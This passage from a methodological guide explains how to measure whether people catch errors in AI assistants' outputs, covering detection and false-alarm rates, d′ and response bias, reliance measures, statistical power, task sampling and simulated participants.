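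A cheaper plan is to test the errors in a separate pilot where most outputs are wrong, although people tend to catch more errors when errors are common. Two or three new people can then try the full session, from consent form to debriefing, with the final instructions and time limit. If one of them uses another AI, needs a hint or runs out of time during a check, the team should fix the cause and repeat the rehearsal with someone new.

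## Measuring whether people checked

The simplest summary of participants' verdicts on the outputs is overall accuracy, the share that are right, but accuracy can rise even if people catch no more errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received AI advice with or without explanations. Explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The overall gain must have come from people following right advice more often.

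Accuracy also depends on how often the assistant fails. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of planted errors, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. People who checked equally well would be 78.5% accurate if the assistant failed 25% of the time, but 67% accurate if it failed 50% of the time.

### Scoring right and wrong outputs separately

Researchers calculate the detection rate from the wrong outputs alone and the false alarm rate from the right outputs alone. They need both, because a participant who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate.

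In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models review restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. The models rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations. But as the accompanying account of how the assistant had worked grew more detailed, one model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. In a study with only wrong outputs, this model would have looked like an almost perfect reviewer, and a suspicious human participant could too.

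### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory separates people's sensitivity from their criterion for rejecting, and gives formulas for calculating both from the two rates. The measure of the criterion is often called response bias. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using the theory to judge how well people oversee AI.

Both measures use the function z, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If D is the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, then:

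sensitivity: d′ = z(D) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½ × [z(D) + z(F)]

A d′ of 0 means people reject right and wrong outputs equally often. A positive c means they are reluctant to reject, and a negative c means they reject readily. In the earlier example, the reviewer's detection rate fell from 77% to 60% and their false alarm rate fell from 23% to 11%. Their d′ stayed at about 1.48, but c rose from 0 to 0.49.

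An interface can shift response bias (c) without changing accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some participants had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ clearly between the interfaces, but people who saw the AI's recommendations needed less evidence to report a theme than people without AI, and their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower. People who could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation had about the same c as those without AI.

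In that study, a "hit" was finding a theme, not catching an AI error, so its values of c do not measure reluctance to reject outputs. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is accepting correct advice and a false alarm is accepting incorrect advice. If a hit were instead rejecting incorrect advice and a false alarm were rejecting correct advice, d′ would stay the same but c would change sign, so researchers have to state which response they count as a hit.

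If nobody rejects a right output, F is 0, z(F) is minus infinity and d′ has no usable value. The usual remedy is to add half a case to each count and one to each total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, writes this as:

corrected rate = (count + 0.5) / (total + 1)

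The team should apply the correction to every rate in every condition, not just to the zeros. The same study leaves "not sure" answers out of d′ and reports them separately. Treating "insufficient information" answers the same way would also work, but if one interface produces many more of them than the other, the two values of d′ will be calculated from different kinds of cases.

### A study in which accuracy rose but detection did not

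The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues shows why the separate counts matter. Twelve employees of a large technology firm, none of whom had taken part in the first two studies, reviewed finished runs of a web-browsing agent powered by GPT-5. Each person did four tasks with the agent's ordinary record of text and screenshots and four with a new interface. In each set of four, two outputs were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the interfaces and their tasks.

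The new interface added a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the relevant step and screenshot. Completed requirements got a green tick, unknown ones a yellow question mark and contradicted ones a red cross. The researchers wrote these annotations by hand but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement the agent wrongly treated as met also got a green tick.

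Participants could use the web freely. They answered yes or no to "Is this result correct?", rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and explained their answer. A timer turned red after five minutes, but they could continue.

Accuracy was 72.9% with the old interface and 77.1% with the new one, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude was not a meaningful improvement. They don't publish the number of trials behind each outcome, but it can be worked out from their results. With 48 trials per interface, the percentages correspond to 35 and 37 correct verdicts. The published results include no rejections of correct outputs with the new interface, so participants accepted all 24 correct outputs and caught 13 wrong ones. With the old interface, the published average time of 232.87 seconds is only possible if participants rejected two correct outputs, which means they also caught 13 wrong ones.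 The trial counts in the table are reconstructed this way, while the times and confidence ratings are published averages.

| Output and verdict | Old interface: trials | Time | Confidence | New interface: trials | Time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, rejected | 13 | 271 s | 3.54 | 13 | 230 s | 4.23 |
| Wrong, accepted | 11 | 252 s | 3.64 | 11 | 234 s | 4.82 |
| Right, rejected | 2 | 151 s | 1.50 | 0 | – | – |
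| Right, accepted | 22 | 208 s | 5.05 | 24 | 211 s | 4.71 |
| All | 48 | 233 s | 4.17 | 48 | 221 s | 4.60 |

Participants caught 13 of 24 errors with each interface, so the apparent gain in accuracy comes entirely from two correct outputs that people rejected with the old interface. Those rejections may have been little more than guesses, because they were quick and the confidence ratings were 1 and 2 out of 7 (an average of 1.50).

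Sensitivity nevertheless rises sharply:

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected detection rate | 13.5 / 25 = 54% | 13.5 / 25 = 54% |
| Corrected false alarm rate | 2.5 / 25 = 10% | 0.5 / 25 = 2% |
| d′ | 0.10 − (−1.28) = 1.38 | 0.10 − (−2.05) = 2.15 |
| c | 0.59 | 0.98 |

Sensitivity is the distance between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so it grows when false alarms fall, even if detection stays the same. In the theory's terms, people with the new interface were better at telling correct output from incorrect output but were also more reluctant to reject it, and the two effects cancelled out in the detection rate.

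The function z also stretches differences near 0% and 100%. If people had instead caught two more errors with the new interface and raised the same two false alarms as before, accuracy would again have been 77.1%, but d′ would have risen only to 1.59. A single false alarm with the new interface would have lowered its d′ from 2.15 to 1.66. With so few trials, this large rise in d′ is weak evidence of better discrimination.

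The calculation also pools all participants, which hides differences between them. Computing d′ for each person would not help much, because each person saw only two wrong and two right outputs per interface. A participant who judged all four correctly would get a corrected d′ of only 1.93, which is below the pooled value for the new interface.

A study like this should therefore report the four counts first, then the two rates, and d′ only as a supplement. If the question is whether an interface helps people catch errors, the team should choose the detection rate as the main measure before the first session.

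Researchers can also ask for a graded judgment instead of a yes or no. The experts in *EduPanel* rated their agreement with each AI score from 1 to 5. The study reports an area under the curve of 0.77, which is the chance that a planted error gets a lower agreement rating than a correct score, counting ties as half. This measure doesn't depend on the cutoff between accepting and rejecting a score, but it can make checking look better than it was. When ratings of 2 or below counted as rejections, the same experts missed 56% of the planted errors.

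### Time to a correct verdict

The new interface's clearest advantage was speed. Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, compared with 271 with the old one. This suggests the links helped them reach the evidence sooner.

However, an average time over correct verdicts leaves out everyone who missed the error, and people may catch different errors with each interface. Suppose the new interface had also helped people catch two difficult errors, each after 290 seconds. The average would have risen to 238 seconds, making the new interface look slower even though it helped people catch more errors. Reporting the time for all four outcomes, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do, makes this easier to spot.

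People can also finish faster because they check less. In the second study, participants spent an average of 542 seconds on a wrong output with the list of requirements and assumptions, and 294 seconds with the linked text. But they judged 65% of the wrong outputs correctly with the list and only 52% with the text. The comparison is rough because the times include thinking aloud and participants did different tasks with each summary. Still, ranking the designs by speed alone would have favoured the one that led to less accurate judgements.

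In the third study, participants spent about as long on the errors they missed as on those they caught, so a long review does not prove that someone checked well.

### Confidence when wrong

Average confidence rose from 4.17 to 4.60 with the new interface. The largest increase, from 3.64 to 4.82, was among people who had accepted a wrong output, so higher average confidence is not enough to show that the interface succeeded.

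In the table, people using the old interface were about 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a right output than when they accepted a wrong one, so they could have used low confidence as a signal to check again. With the new interface, this difference disappeared, and confidence was slightly higher for the wrong outputs, a change that the averages don't show. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks on requirements the agent had not really met may have contributed to this change.

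A useful measure is the difference between people's average confidence in the correct outputs they accept and in the wrong outputs they accept. This can mislead when few people miss an error, because the average for wrong outputs is then based on only a few ratings. People also use the confidence scale differently, so a few habitually confident participants can shift a small group's average.

### Rejecting an output and correcting it

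A participant can reject a wrong output for a bad reason. For example, someone might reject the Highland Park apartment because the rent seems high, without noticing that it is in the wrong city. Chen and colleagues separate these cases by recording a "right-reason hit" only when the reviewer names the requirement the output violates. Their AI reviewers named the requirement in 98% of catches.

Researchers can ask participants for a reason after each verdict and have two colleagues score the reasons without knowing which interface the participant used. This shows whether participants found the actual error, but it underrates anyone who senses a problem and can't explain it.

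A corrected final answer is stronger evidence that the person and the assistant can produce a usable result, but it requires more than checking. The three participants who noticed the estimated price in the aquarium task never reached the right figure, so scoring only final answers would give them the same score as people who noticed nothing.

Counting corrections can also miss errors that participants detected. The experts in *EduPanel* rated every video before seeing the AI's score, so an expert with a good first rating had no reason to change it, even after detecting an error in the AI's score. They changed their rating in 21% of the cases with a planted error and 17% of those with a correct AI score, but these figures don't show that they ignored the errors they detected. It is best to record separately whether the participant rejected the output, named the error and supplied the right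 answer.

### What people opened and looked at

Logs of clicks and opened pages can show why someone missed an error. In the apartment example, three pages reveal that the agent searched the wrong city. Suppose participants catch 12 of 24 such errors with each of two interfaces. Nine of the 12 misses with interface A come from people who never opened a revealing page, while nine of the 12 with interface B come from people who opened one and still accepted the apartment. The detection rates are identical, but designers need to get more people to open those pages in A and make the evidence clearer in B.

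Logs are also more reliable than people's own reports of how carefully they checked. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, six of the twelve participants believed at some point that they had checked thoroughly when they had missed information. Five did not open all the screenshots when several supported one piece of evidence.

However, people can open a page without making a useful check. In the third study, ten of the twelve participants checked parts that were easy to verify, such as calculations or whether the screenshots matched the text, but people who did this often missed errors elsewhere. A log would show plenty of activity for them, and it would miss someone who spotted an error from memory or looked up the answer on a phone. Before the study, the team should list the pages that reveal each error, then count visits to those pages instead of all clicks.

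Eye tracking records where people look. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software practitioners reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which ones across participants. Participants' eyes rested longer on labelled code, by up to 60% for more complex passages. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a sign of thoroughness, did not change.

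The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score whether participants found them, so the study can't show whether the extra looking helped. People can also look at a problem without noticing it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites research from 2001 in which people reading medical images often looked at an injury but failed to report it. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, gaze and physiological signals did not reliably show whether participants had caught a defect, though participants who fixed a defect spent a larger share of the task not typing. Eye tracking may help explain a difference in detection, but it is a poor substitute for measuring detection.

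### Ratings of workload and usefulness

In workload questionnaires, participants rate how demanding a task felt. A lower rating is a good result if they caught at least as many errors as before. The rating alone is ambiguous, because the easiest way to do the task is to accept everything unread.

People's opinions of an interface sometimes match how well it helps them check. Eight participants in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ranked the summaries by how well they supported checking. On average, they put the list of requirements first, the linked text second and the flowchart last, the same order as the detection rates. They ranked the agent's full original record above all three for checking, but participants liked it least overall. Choosing a design by popularity could therefore lead a team to the opposite conclusion from choosing by perceived support for checking.

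### Measures that need the person's own answer first

Because agreement with the advice doesn't by itself show reliance, some researchers ask participants for an answer before showing the advice and again afterwards. They then analyze only the cases where the first answer differed from the advice.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two such measures:

- **Relative AI reliance:** Of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
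- **Relative self-reliance:** Of the cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, use similar names but also count cases in which the person and the advice were wrong in different ways. The choice of denominator can matter a great deal. Suppose participants receive wrong advice 40 times:

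| First answer | Cases | Final answer differs from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 15 | 12 |
| Wrong, but different from the advice | 15 | 6 |
| Wrong, and the same as the advice | 10 | 0 |

Relative self-reliance is 12 out of 15 (80%) by the first definition and 18 out of 30 (60%) by Bo and colleagues' definition. The detection rate, which can be calculated without a first answer, is 18 out of 40 (45%). All three figures describe the same behaviour, so researchers have to report which cases they counted.

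If participants answer before seeing the advice, researchers can also calculate how much they could have gained by using it better. Bo and colleagues gave 400 people difficult reasoning questions from a law school admission test, with advice from GPT-4o that was right half the time. Participants got 36% right alone and 46% after seeing the advice. They would have got 62% right if they had always chosen the better of their first answer and GPT-4o's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise assumes that researchers know the person's own prediction, so that they can compare the result with the best possible combination of that prediction and the AI's.

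Asking for an answer first has the drawback of changing the task. Bo and colleagues did it partly to make online participants engage with the questions, and they warn that showing advice immediately can artificially inflate over-reliance. But many assistants give a finished answer before the user has thought about the problem. Studies of these assistants that require a first answer probably make people look more independent than they would be in ordinary use.

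### What the 2026 review found

Raees and Papangelis examined which measures researchers use. They selected 22 studies, most from 2023 to 2025, that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Twenty had people decide before seeing the advice, and four showed the advice immediately. Two studies used both procedures and are included in both counts.

The most common measure, used in 16 studies, was the accuracy of the final decision. Thirteen studies reported over-reliance but only eight reported under-reliance, so some could have missed that an interface merely made people reject more of the AI's advice. Ten reported relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. Eight asked participants about confidence, and five about mental demand or workload. Raees and Papangelis conclude that researchers have not agreed on common measures, and that trust and confidence ratings don't show whether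 people rely on AI appropriately.

The review is a helpful guide to the terms, but two formulas in its appendix are wrong. The formula for relative self-reliance has the same sum in the numerator and denominator, so it always equals 1. The formula for weight of advice, which measures how far someone moves a numerical estimate towards the advice, is inverted. It should divide the change in the person's estimate by the distance between their initial estimate and the advice.

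Most of the reviewed studies used classification tasks with a fixed set of answers, and Raees and Papangelis describe generative AI as largely unexplored. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that the older measures transfer badly to chatbots because a conversation may have no single moment of decision, and a user can accept part of an answer and reject the rest. The paper suggests recording source clicks, planting errors and measuring how much a user's draft differs from the final text.

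The amount of editing is easy to calculate, but it is a poor measure of checking unless researchers also look at what changed. Correcting the city in an apartment search takes two words, while reformatting a report can change every line and leave all its errors in place. For programs, travel plans and agents' finished work, it is more informative to score whether the seeded error remains.

Measures that need a first answer also leave fewer cases to analyze. If twelve people each see two wrong outputs with an interface, there are 24 chances to catch an error. If only 36% of their first answers were right, as in the admission test questions, relative self-reliance would be calculated from about nine of those 24 cases.

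## What a dozen participants can and cannot show

Even a carefully measured result may not hold for other people or tasks. Most studies of AI assistants have too few participants to show whether it does, so researchers need to know which conclusions a small sample supports.

### How large the samples usually are

Twelve is a typical number of participants. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026) surveyed 48 papers on systems that use language models to make or explore charts, maps and other graphics. Twenty-five of the papers included a user study, with a median of 12 participants and a mean of 13.8. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers on 39 systems in which people work with an AI model. Only five had more than 30 participants.

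Small samples were common long before chatbots. *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* (Caine, 2016) counted the participants in studies from the 2014 CHI conference, a major venue for research on human-computer interaction. The most common number was 12, the median was 18, and 70% of studies had fewer than 30 people. *Small, Medium, Large?* (Ortloff, Martius and colleagues, 2025) found higher medians in CHI papers from 2019 to 2023, with 28.5 participants for within-subjects designs and 50 for between-subjects. But it counted only papers that reported effect sizes, so it left out purely qualitative studies, which tend to have fewer participants.

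Samples are often small because sessions are long and experts are hard to recruit. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a study of chat assistants with graphical interfaces, each of the 36 recruits was paid $30 for a session of about an hour and a half, so the study needed about 54 hours of sessions. *What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?* (2021) examined accessibility studies from 1994 to 2019 and found that groups of specialists had a median of seven participants.

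Many studies are also exploratory, and researchers consider a small sample sufficient for that purpose. *CollaClassroom* (2025), a study of a learning platform with AI support, justifies its 12 students partly by earlier findings that five to ten people reveal most usability problems. That rule works only for common problems. A sample of ten people has a 97% chance of including at least one who has a problem that affects 30% of users, but only a 40% chance for a problem that affects 5%. The rule also doesn't tell researchers how many people they need to compare two systems.

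Caine argues that no threshold separates samples that are too small from those that are large enough. Each additional participant adds information, but less than the one before. A more useful question is therefore how large a difference a given sample can detect.

### The difference that twelve people can detect

A study's power is its chance of producing a statistically significant result when a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a significance threshold of 5%.

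In a within-subjects study, they calculate the difference between each person's scores with the two systems. Dividing the average of these differences by their standard deviation gives the standardised difference, *d*. The number of people needed is then approximately:

n ≈ 7.85 / d²

The figure 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)². A result is significant if it is at least 1.960 standard errors from zero, and the true difference has to be another 0.842 standard errors larger for 80% of studies to reach that threshold. Small studies need about two more people than the formula gives, because they estimate the standard deviation from few data. The table includes this correction.

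| Standardised difference | People needed for 80% power | Power with 12 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 199 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 34 | 35% |
| 0.8 | 15 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 12 | 81% |

A study with twelve participants can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.9 standard deviations. If the time people save with a new interface has a standard deviation of 60 seconds, the average saving has to be at least about 54 seconds for the study to detect it reliably.

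Researchers conventionally call a standardized difference of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but don't always apply these labels consistently. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) planned for 16 participants on the basis of a difference of 0.8, which it calls medium. Caine writes that a within-subjects study with 17 people has a power of only 0.49 to find a large effect. That figure matches a paired difference of 0.5, whereas the power for 0.8 would be about 0.87. Stating the difference in seconds or percentage points avoids this confusion.

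Detection rates are especially hard to compare because each person sees so few wrong outputs. Suppose twelve people each judge two wrong outputs per interface, as in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, and catch about half. By chance alone, the difference between a person's two detection rates would have a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points, so the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 45 points or more. With four wrong outputs per interface, the standard deviation would fall to about 35 points and the smallest detectable gap to about 32.

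In the second study, the flowchart and the list of requirements differed by 26 points. Reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 31 participants if each judged two wrong outputs per interface, or about 17 if each judged four.

A power calculation is only a starting point for deciding how many people to recruit. *MAESTRO*'s calculation gave 24, but its counterbalancing required a multiple of 16, so the researchers aimed for 32 and recruited 36 in case some dropped out. They lost two people's data to technical failures and excluded one participant who failed all four main tasks. That left 33, which is not a multiple of 16, so the final groups could not be exactly equal.

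Researchers studying checking should not exclude a participant who fails every task, because that person may have accepted everything the assistant produced. They should set the rules for excluding people before the first session, and failing to catch errors should not be grounds for exclusion.

### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

With twelve participants, a difference is statistically significant only if it is at least 0.64 standard deviations in the sample. If the true difference is 0.5 standard deviations, every significant result will overestimate it.

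Suppose a new interface really saves an average of 20 seconds per task, and people's savings have a standard deviation of 40 seconds. In a sample of a dozen participants with that same standard deviation, only an average saving of 25 seconds or more would be significant. About 35% of such studies would find a significant saving. If only those were published, readers would conclude that the interface saves more time than it does.

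The problem is worse for smaller effects. If the true difference is 0.2, a significant result overstates it at least threefold, and about one significant result in twenty points in the wrong direction.

Published results loosely fit this pattern. In the CHI papers that Ortloff and colleagues analysed, smaller studies tended to report larger effects, with correlations of −0.24 for within-subjects designs and −0.29 for between-subjects ones. They suggest that some papers may report effect sizes only for significant results, and that journals and conferences may favour such results. Researchers may also choose small samples when they have good reason to expect a large effect, which would produce the same correlation without any exaggeration.

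The size of an effect in a small study is therefore a poor basis for planning the next one. Suppose a study of twelve people finds a difference of 0.9, and another team uses that figure to plan a replication. The formula again gives a sample size of twelve. If the true difference is 0.5, the replication has only a 35% chance of detecting it, and the team may wrongly conclude that the original result was false.

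*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) used a better method. The researchers ran a pilot with 57 people and fitted a statistical model to the data. They then replaced the pilot's effects with target values they had chosen, but still used the pilot to estimate how much people's answers varied. With this model they generated artificial datasets of 100 to 500 participants. They settled on 300 participants and ended up with 304.

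### What HANSEL's accuracy result leaves open

A small study can also miss a real effect. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, 14 people were right 82.1% of the time with HANSEL and 75.0% with chat, a difference that was not significant.

Their statistical model gives the difference as a coefficient of 0.71, with a standard error of 0.67. The coefficient is the logarithm of an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 75% accuracy means odds of 3. The 95% confidence interval follows from the two published numbers:

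0.71 ± 1.96 × 0.67 = −0.60 to 2.02

Converted from logarithms, these limits are odds ratios of about 0.55 and 7.6. If accuracy on a task is 75% in the chat interface, accuracy with HANSEL could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 96%, so the data are compatible with either a large improvement or a worrying decline.

The agent's wrong answers are more relevant to over-reliance. Participants corrected 19 of 28 with HANSEL and 17 of 28 with chat, a gain of 7 percentage points. Even if every case were independent, the margin of error would be about 25 points, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 32.

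Zhang and colleagues write that participants' tendency to trust the evidence too readily did not lower overall accuracy. That is true of their sample, but a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that over-reliance stayed the same.

To show that an interface does no harm, researchers have to decide in advance how large a decline would matter. If they choose 10 points, the whole confidence interval for the change has to lie above −10. If HANSEL has no effect on how often people correct the agent's wrong answers, a study with two wrong answers per interface would need roughly 180 people for an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-point decline.

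The time saving is much clearer. It is estimated at 43.2 seconds with a standard error of 10.0, giving an interval of about 24 to 63 seconds. Fourteen participants were enough to show that people were faster with HANSEL on these tasks, but far too few to show whether it made them more accurate.

### Tasks are a sample too

These intervals for HANSEL also depend on the eight tasks in the study. A tool that reopens web pages may save a lot of time when the agent has applied several search filters and very little when the answer is a single price. With eight other tasks, the average saving could be quite different, even for the same people.

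Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (Clark, 1973) criticised language researchers for testing people on a small set of words and drawing conclusions about words in general. *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) made the same argument about the materials in social psychology experiments.

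Suppose *n* people each do *k* tasks, half with each system, and each task appears equally often with both. The variance of the estimated difference between the systems is then:

variance = P / n + T / k + 4E / (n × k)

*P* is the variance of the system's advantage from person to person, *T* is its variance from task to task, and *E* is the remaining variance in a single result. Recruiting more people reduces the terms containing *P* and *E* but not *T* / *k*, which falls only when the study includes more tasks.

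Suppose the time one system saves has a standard deviation of 20 seconds between people, 30 seconds between tasks, and 50 seconds for the remaining variation in single results. The table shows what each source adds to the variance, in seconds squared, and the resulting 95% margin of error.

| Plan | People | Tasks | Remainder | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 people, 8 tasks | 33 | 113 | 104 | ±31 s |
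| 48 people, same 8 tasks | 8 | 113 | 26 | ±24 s |
| 1,000 people, same 8 tasks | under 1 | 113 | 1 | ±21 s |
| 12 people, 16 tasks each | 33 | 56 | 52 | ±23 s |
| 12 people, 8 tasks each from a pool of 24 | 33 | 38 | 104 | ±26 s |

Doubling the number of tasks narrows the margin slightly more than quadrupling the number of people. Even a thousand people couldn't bring it below about 21 seconds, because they would all do the same eight tasks. The true margins are somewhat wider, since eight tasks give only a rough estimate of how much tasks vary.

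The last plan is often the most practical because it doesn't lengthen the session. Each participant does eight tasks from a pool of 24, so four people do each task, two with each system. The team has to prepare and pre-test three times as many tasks, but this takes only the researchers' time. METR's 2025 trial had sixteen developers, but they worked on 246 different issues.

Researchers usually account for differences among both people and tasks with a mixed-effects model. The full version estimates the average difference between the systems while letting the starting level and the benefit from the new system vary by person and by task. It treats the people and tasks as samples from larger populations, so the interval around the average difference reflects the uncertainty about both.

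Zhang and colleagues used a simpler version, which allows for people who are faster or slower overall and tasks that are easier or harder, but assumes that HANSEL saves everyone the same amount of time on every task. If the saving varies, the interval from 24 to 63 seconds is probably too narrow for conclusions about new people and new tasks.

With only eight tasks, the full model may give unreliable estimates of how much the benefit varies, so researchers should also show the difference for each task. An average saving of 40 seconds is much more convincing if participants saved time on seven of the eight tasks than if one task accounts for most of the saving. Researchers can also limit their conclusion to the tasks they used, which is accurate but less useful.

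### What a small study does support

A dozen people are enough to show that a behaviour exists. If one participant accepts a wrong answer because of a green tick beside it, designers know that this can happen. A sample of twelve has a 93% chance of including at least one person who shows a behaviour found in 20% of users, and a 72% chance if the behaviour is found in 10%.

A dozen participants can't show that a behaviour is rare, or precisely how common it is. If none of the twelve shows it, up to 22% of users might still do so. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that six of twelve people wrongly believed at some point that they had checked thoroughly. The 95% interval for the share of all users is about 21% to 79%, assuming the participants are typical users. It is therefore fair to report that "several participants" held this belief, but not that "half of users" do.

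Small studies are also good for learning how a tool has its effect, because researchers can watch every session closely. In the recordings of correctly answered tasks, moves between the agent's answer and an outside browser made up 39.0% of all moves with chat and 9.6% with HANSEL. Participants opened HANSEL's evidence pages in all 56 trials with the tool, and in 54 of them immediately after reading the agent's answer. These details make a time saving more believable because they show how participants spent their time.

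A dozen participants are often enough to detect large effects on time because every completed task provides a measurement, whereas only the wrong outputs provide data on whether people catch errors. A small study can also suggest hypotheses for a larger one. For instance, Dissanayake and colleagues found that people caught far fewer errors after one correct output, but testing this would require a new study designed for that purpose.

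### Exploratory and confirmatory claims

A study can usefully look for patterns without starting from a hypothesis, but a p-value is hard to interpret if researchers chose the comparison after seeing the data. If a team makes 20 independent comparisons at the 0.05 significance level and none of the differences is real, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result.

Correcting for multiple comparisons requires more participants. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) lowered its significance threshold from 5% to 1.25%, the usual correction for four comparisons. To detect a difference of 0.5 between two groups with a one-sided test, the study then needed about 78 people per group, compared with about 51 without the correction. A study of twelve people is too small for many such corrections, so the team should choose one main measure and label everything else exploratory.

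*The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) studied 79 students. The researchers based their sample size on one comparison between two assistants and warned that this did not guarantee enough power for other analyses. They labelled the analyses within each group of about 40 people exploratory, and reported intervals calculated by resampling the data 5,000 times.

Researchers who call a small study a "pilot" should say what they mean by the term. *What Do We Mean by “Pilot Study”* (2026), a review of papers at CHI, notes that human-computer interaction has no shared definition of it, unlike medicine, nursing and education. Some readers will think the study only tested the equipment, and others will take it as early evidence for a result.

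### Reporting the results

A report should give the main difference in seconds or percentage points, with an interval. This matters even when the two systems score the same, as in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. The difference in detection is zero, but the interfaces could still differ considerably. A useful summary might read:

"Participants caught 13 of 24 errors with each interface. The margin of error on the difference is 28 percentage points, so we cannot say whether the new interface changes how many errors people catch."

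The report should include a table or chart of the results for each task and each participant. With twelve people, this takes little space and lets readers see whether one person or one task produced the difference between conditions. The report should also list each excluded participant and the reason, and show whether including them changes the main result.

Caine recommends reporting both the sample size that a power analysis calls for and the actual number, and explaining any shortfall. For example, a researcher could write, "Detecting a 15-point difference would have required about 90 people. We recruited 12 because few data journalists were available." This is more informative than just saying that the sample was small.

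If the results suggest something worth testing, the team can preregister a follow-up study by publishing the hypothesis, main measure, sample size, rules for excluding people and planned analysis before collecting data. The follow-up needs new participants, because testing a pattern on the people whose results suggested it would almost guarantee confirming it. Preferably, the tasks should be new too.

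Another option is to run a small study twice. *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025) did this because a large class was unlikely ever to be available, and based its conclusions on trends that appeared both times. A pattern that appears twice is more convincing than one that appears once, but if the true difference is 0.5, two studies of twelve people each will both miss it 42% of the time. Combining the two estimates is therefore better than counting how many were significant.

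### Larger online experiments

Online experiments can reach hundreds of people. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether short prompts make people more critical when they examine an AI system's plan, the list of steps it proposes to follow. Their 214 participants used AI to help with writing tasks such as analysing product reviews. One group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth saw no prompt.

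Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to people's mental workload. Using both prompts was no better. But users thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a small study that relied on opinions might have recommended the less effective prompt. Ghosh and colleagues also had 12 people think aloud while using the prompts and then interviewed them. It makes sense to measure the effect with a large group and use a small one to help explain it.

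Splitting 214 people into four groups leaves only about 53 in each. With one score per person, a comparison of two groups that size can reliably detect a difference of about 0.55 standard deviations. If people's scores with two systems correlate at 0.5, a within-subjects study of about 30 people would be just as precise. Larger online studies are most valuable when a within-subjects design is impossible, for example because a prompt about assumptions might change how people read every later plan.

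Online studies can also lose many participants. For *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) recruited 76 people to edit AI-written summaries. Sixty-four finished, but they excluded 18 for finishing in under five minutes and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. That left 30 people in three groups of 8 to 13.

Excluding people who changed nothing is risky, because they may have been satisfied with the summary. Gröner and Chiou therefore repeated their analysis with looser exclusion rules, and their conclusions did not change significantly. In a study of over-reliance, researchers want to measure whether people accept the assistant's work unchanged, so they can't exclude anyone for doing that. They need a separate sign of inattention, such as a wrong answer to a simple question about the instructions.

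Online experiments work best for short tasks that ordinary people can do. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* used fact-checking questions, and participants took a median of 32 minutes. Making a newspaper map or reviewing a large program takes longer and requires skills that few online participants have. For such work, giving each participant more tasks is often more practical than finding hundreds of experts. The team can spread the tasks over two shorter sessions to limit fatigue, although some people won't return for the second, and those who do will have had more practice.

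### Simulated participants

Some researchers now use AI models in place of human participants. This is fast and cheap, but several recent comparisons show that simulated participants can lead to different conclusions than real ones.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a customer service agent based on GPT-4o on requests such as changing an order or returning a product. When they changed only the model that played the customer, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A team comparing two agents could easily mistake a gap that large for a difference in quality.

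They then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and had people from four countries act as customers. With simulated customers, the agent had succeeded 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the time at the six levels, an average of 50%. With participants from the United States, the average was fairly close, at 45.2%. But the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs.

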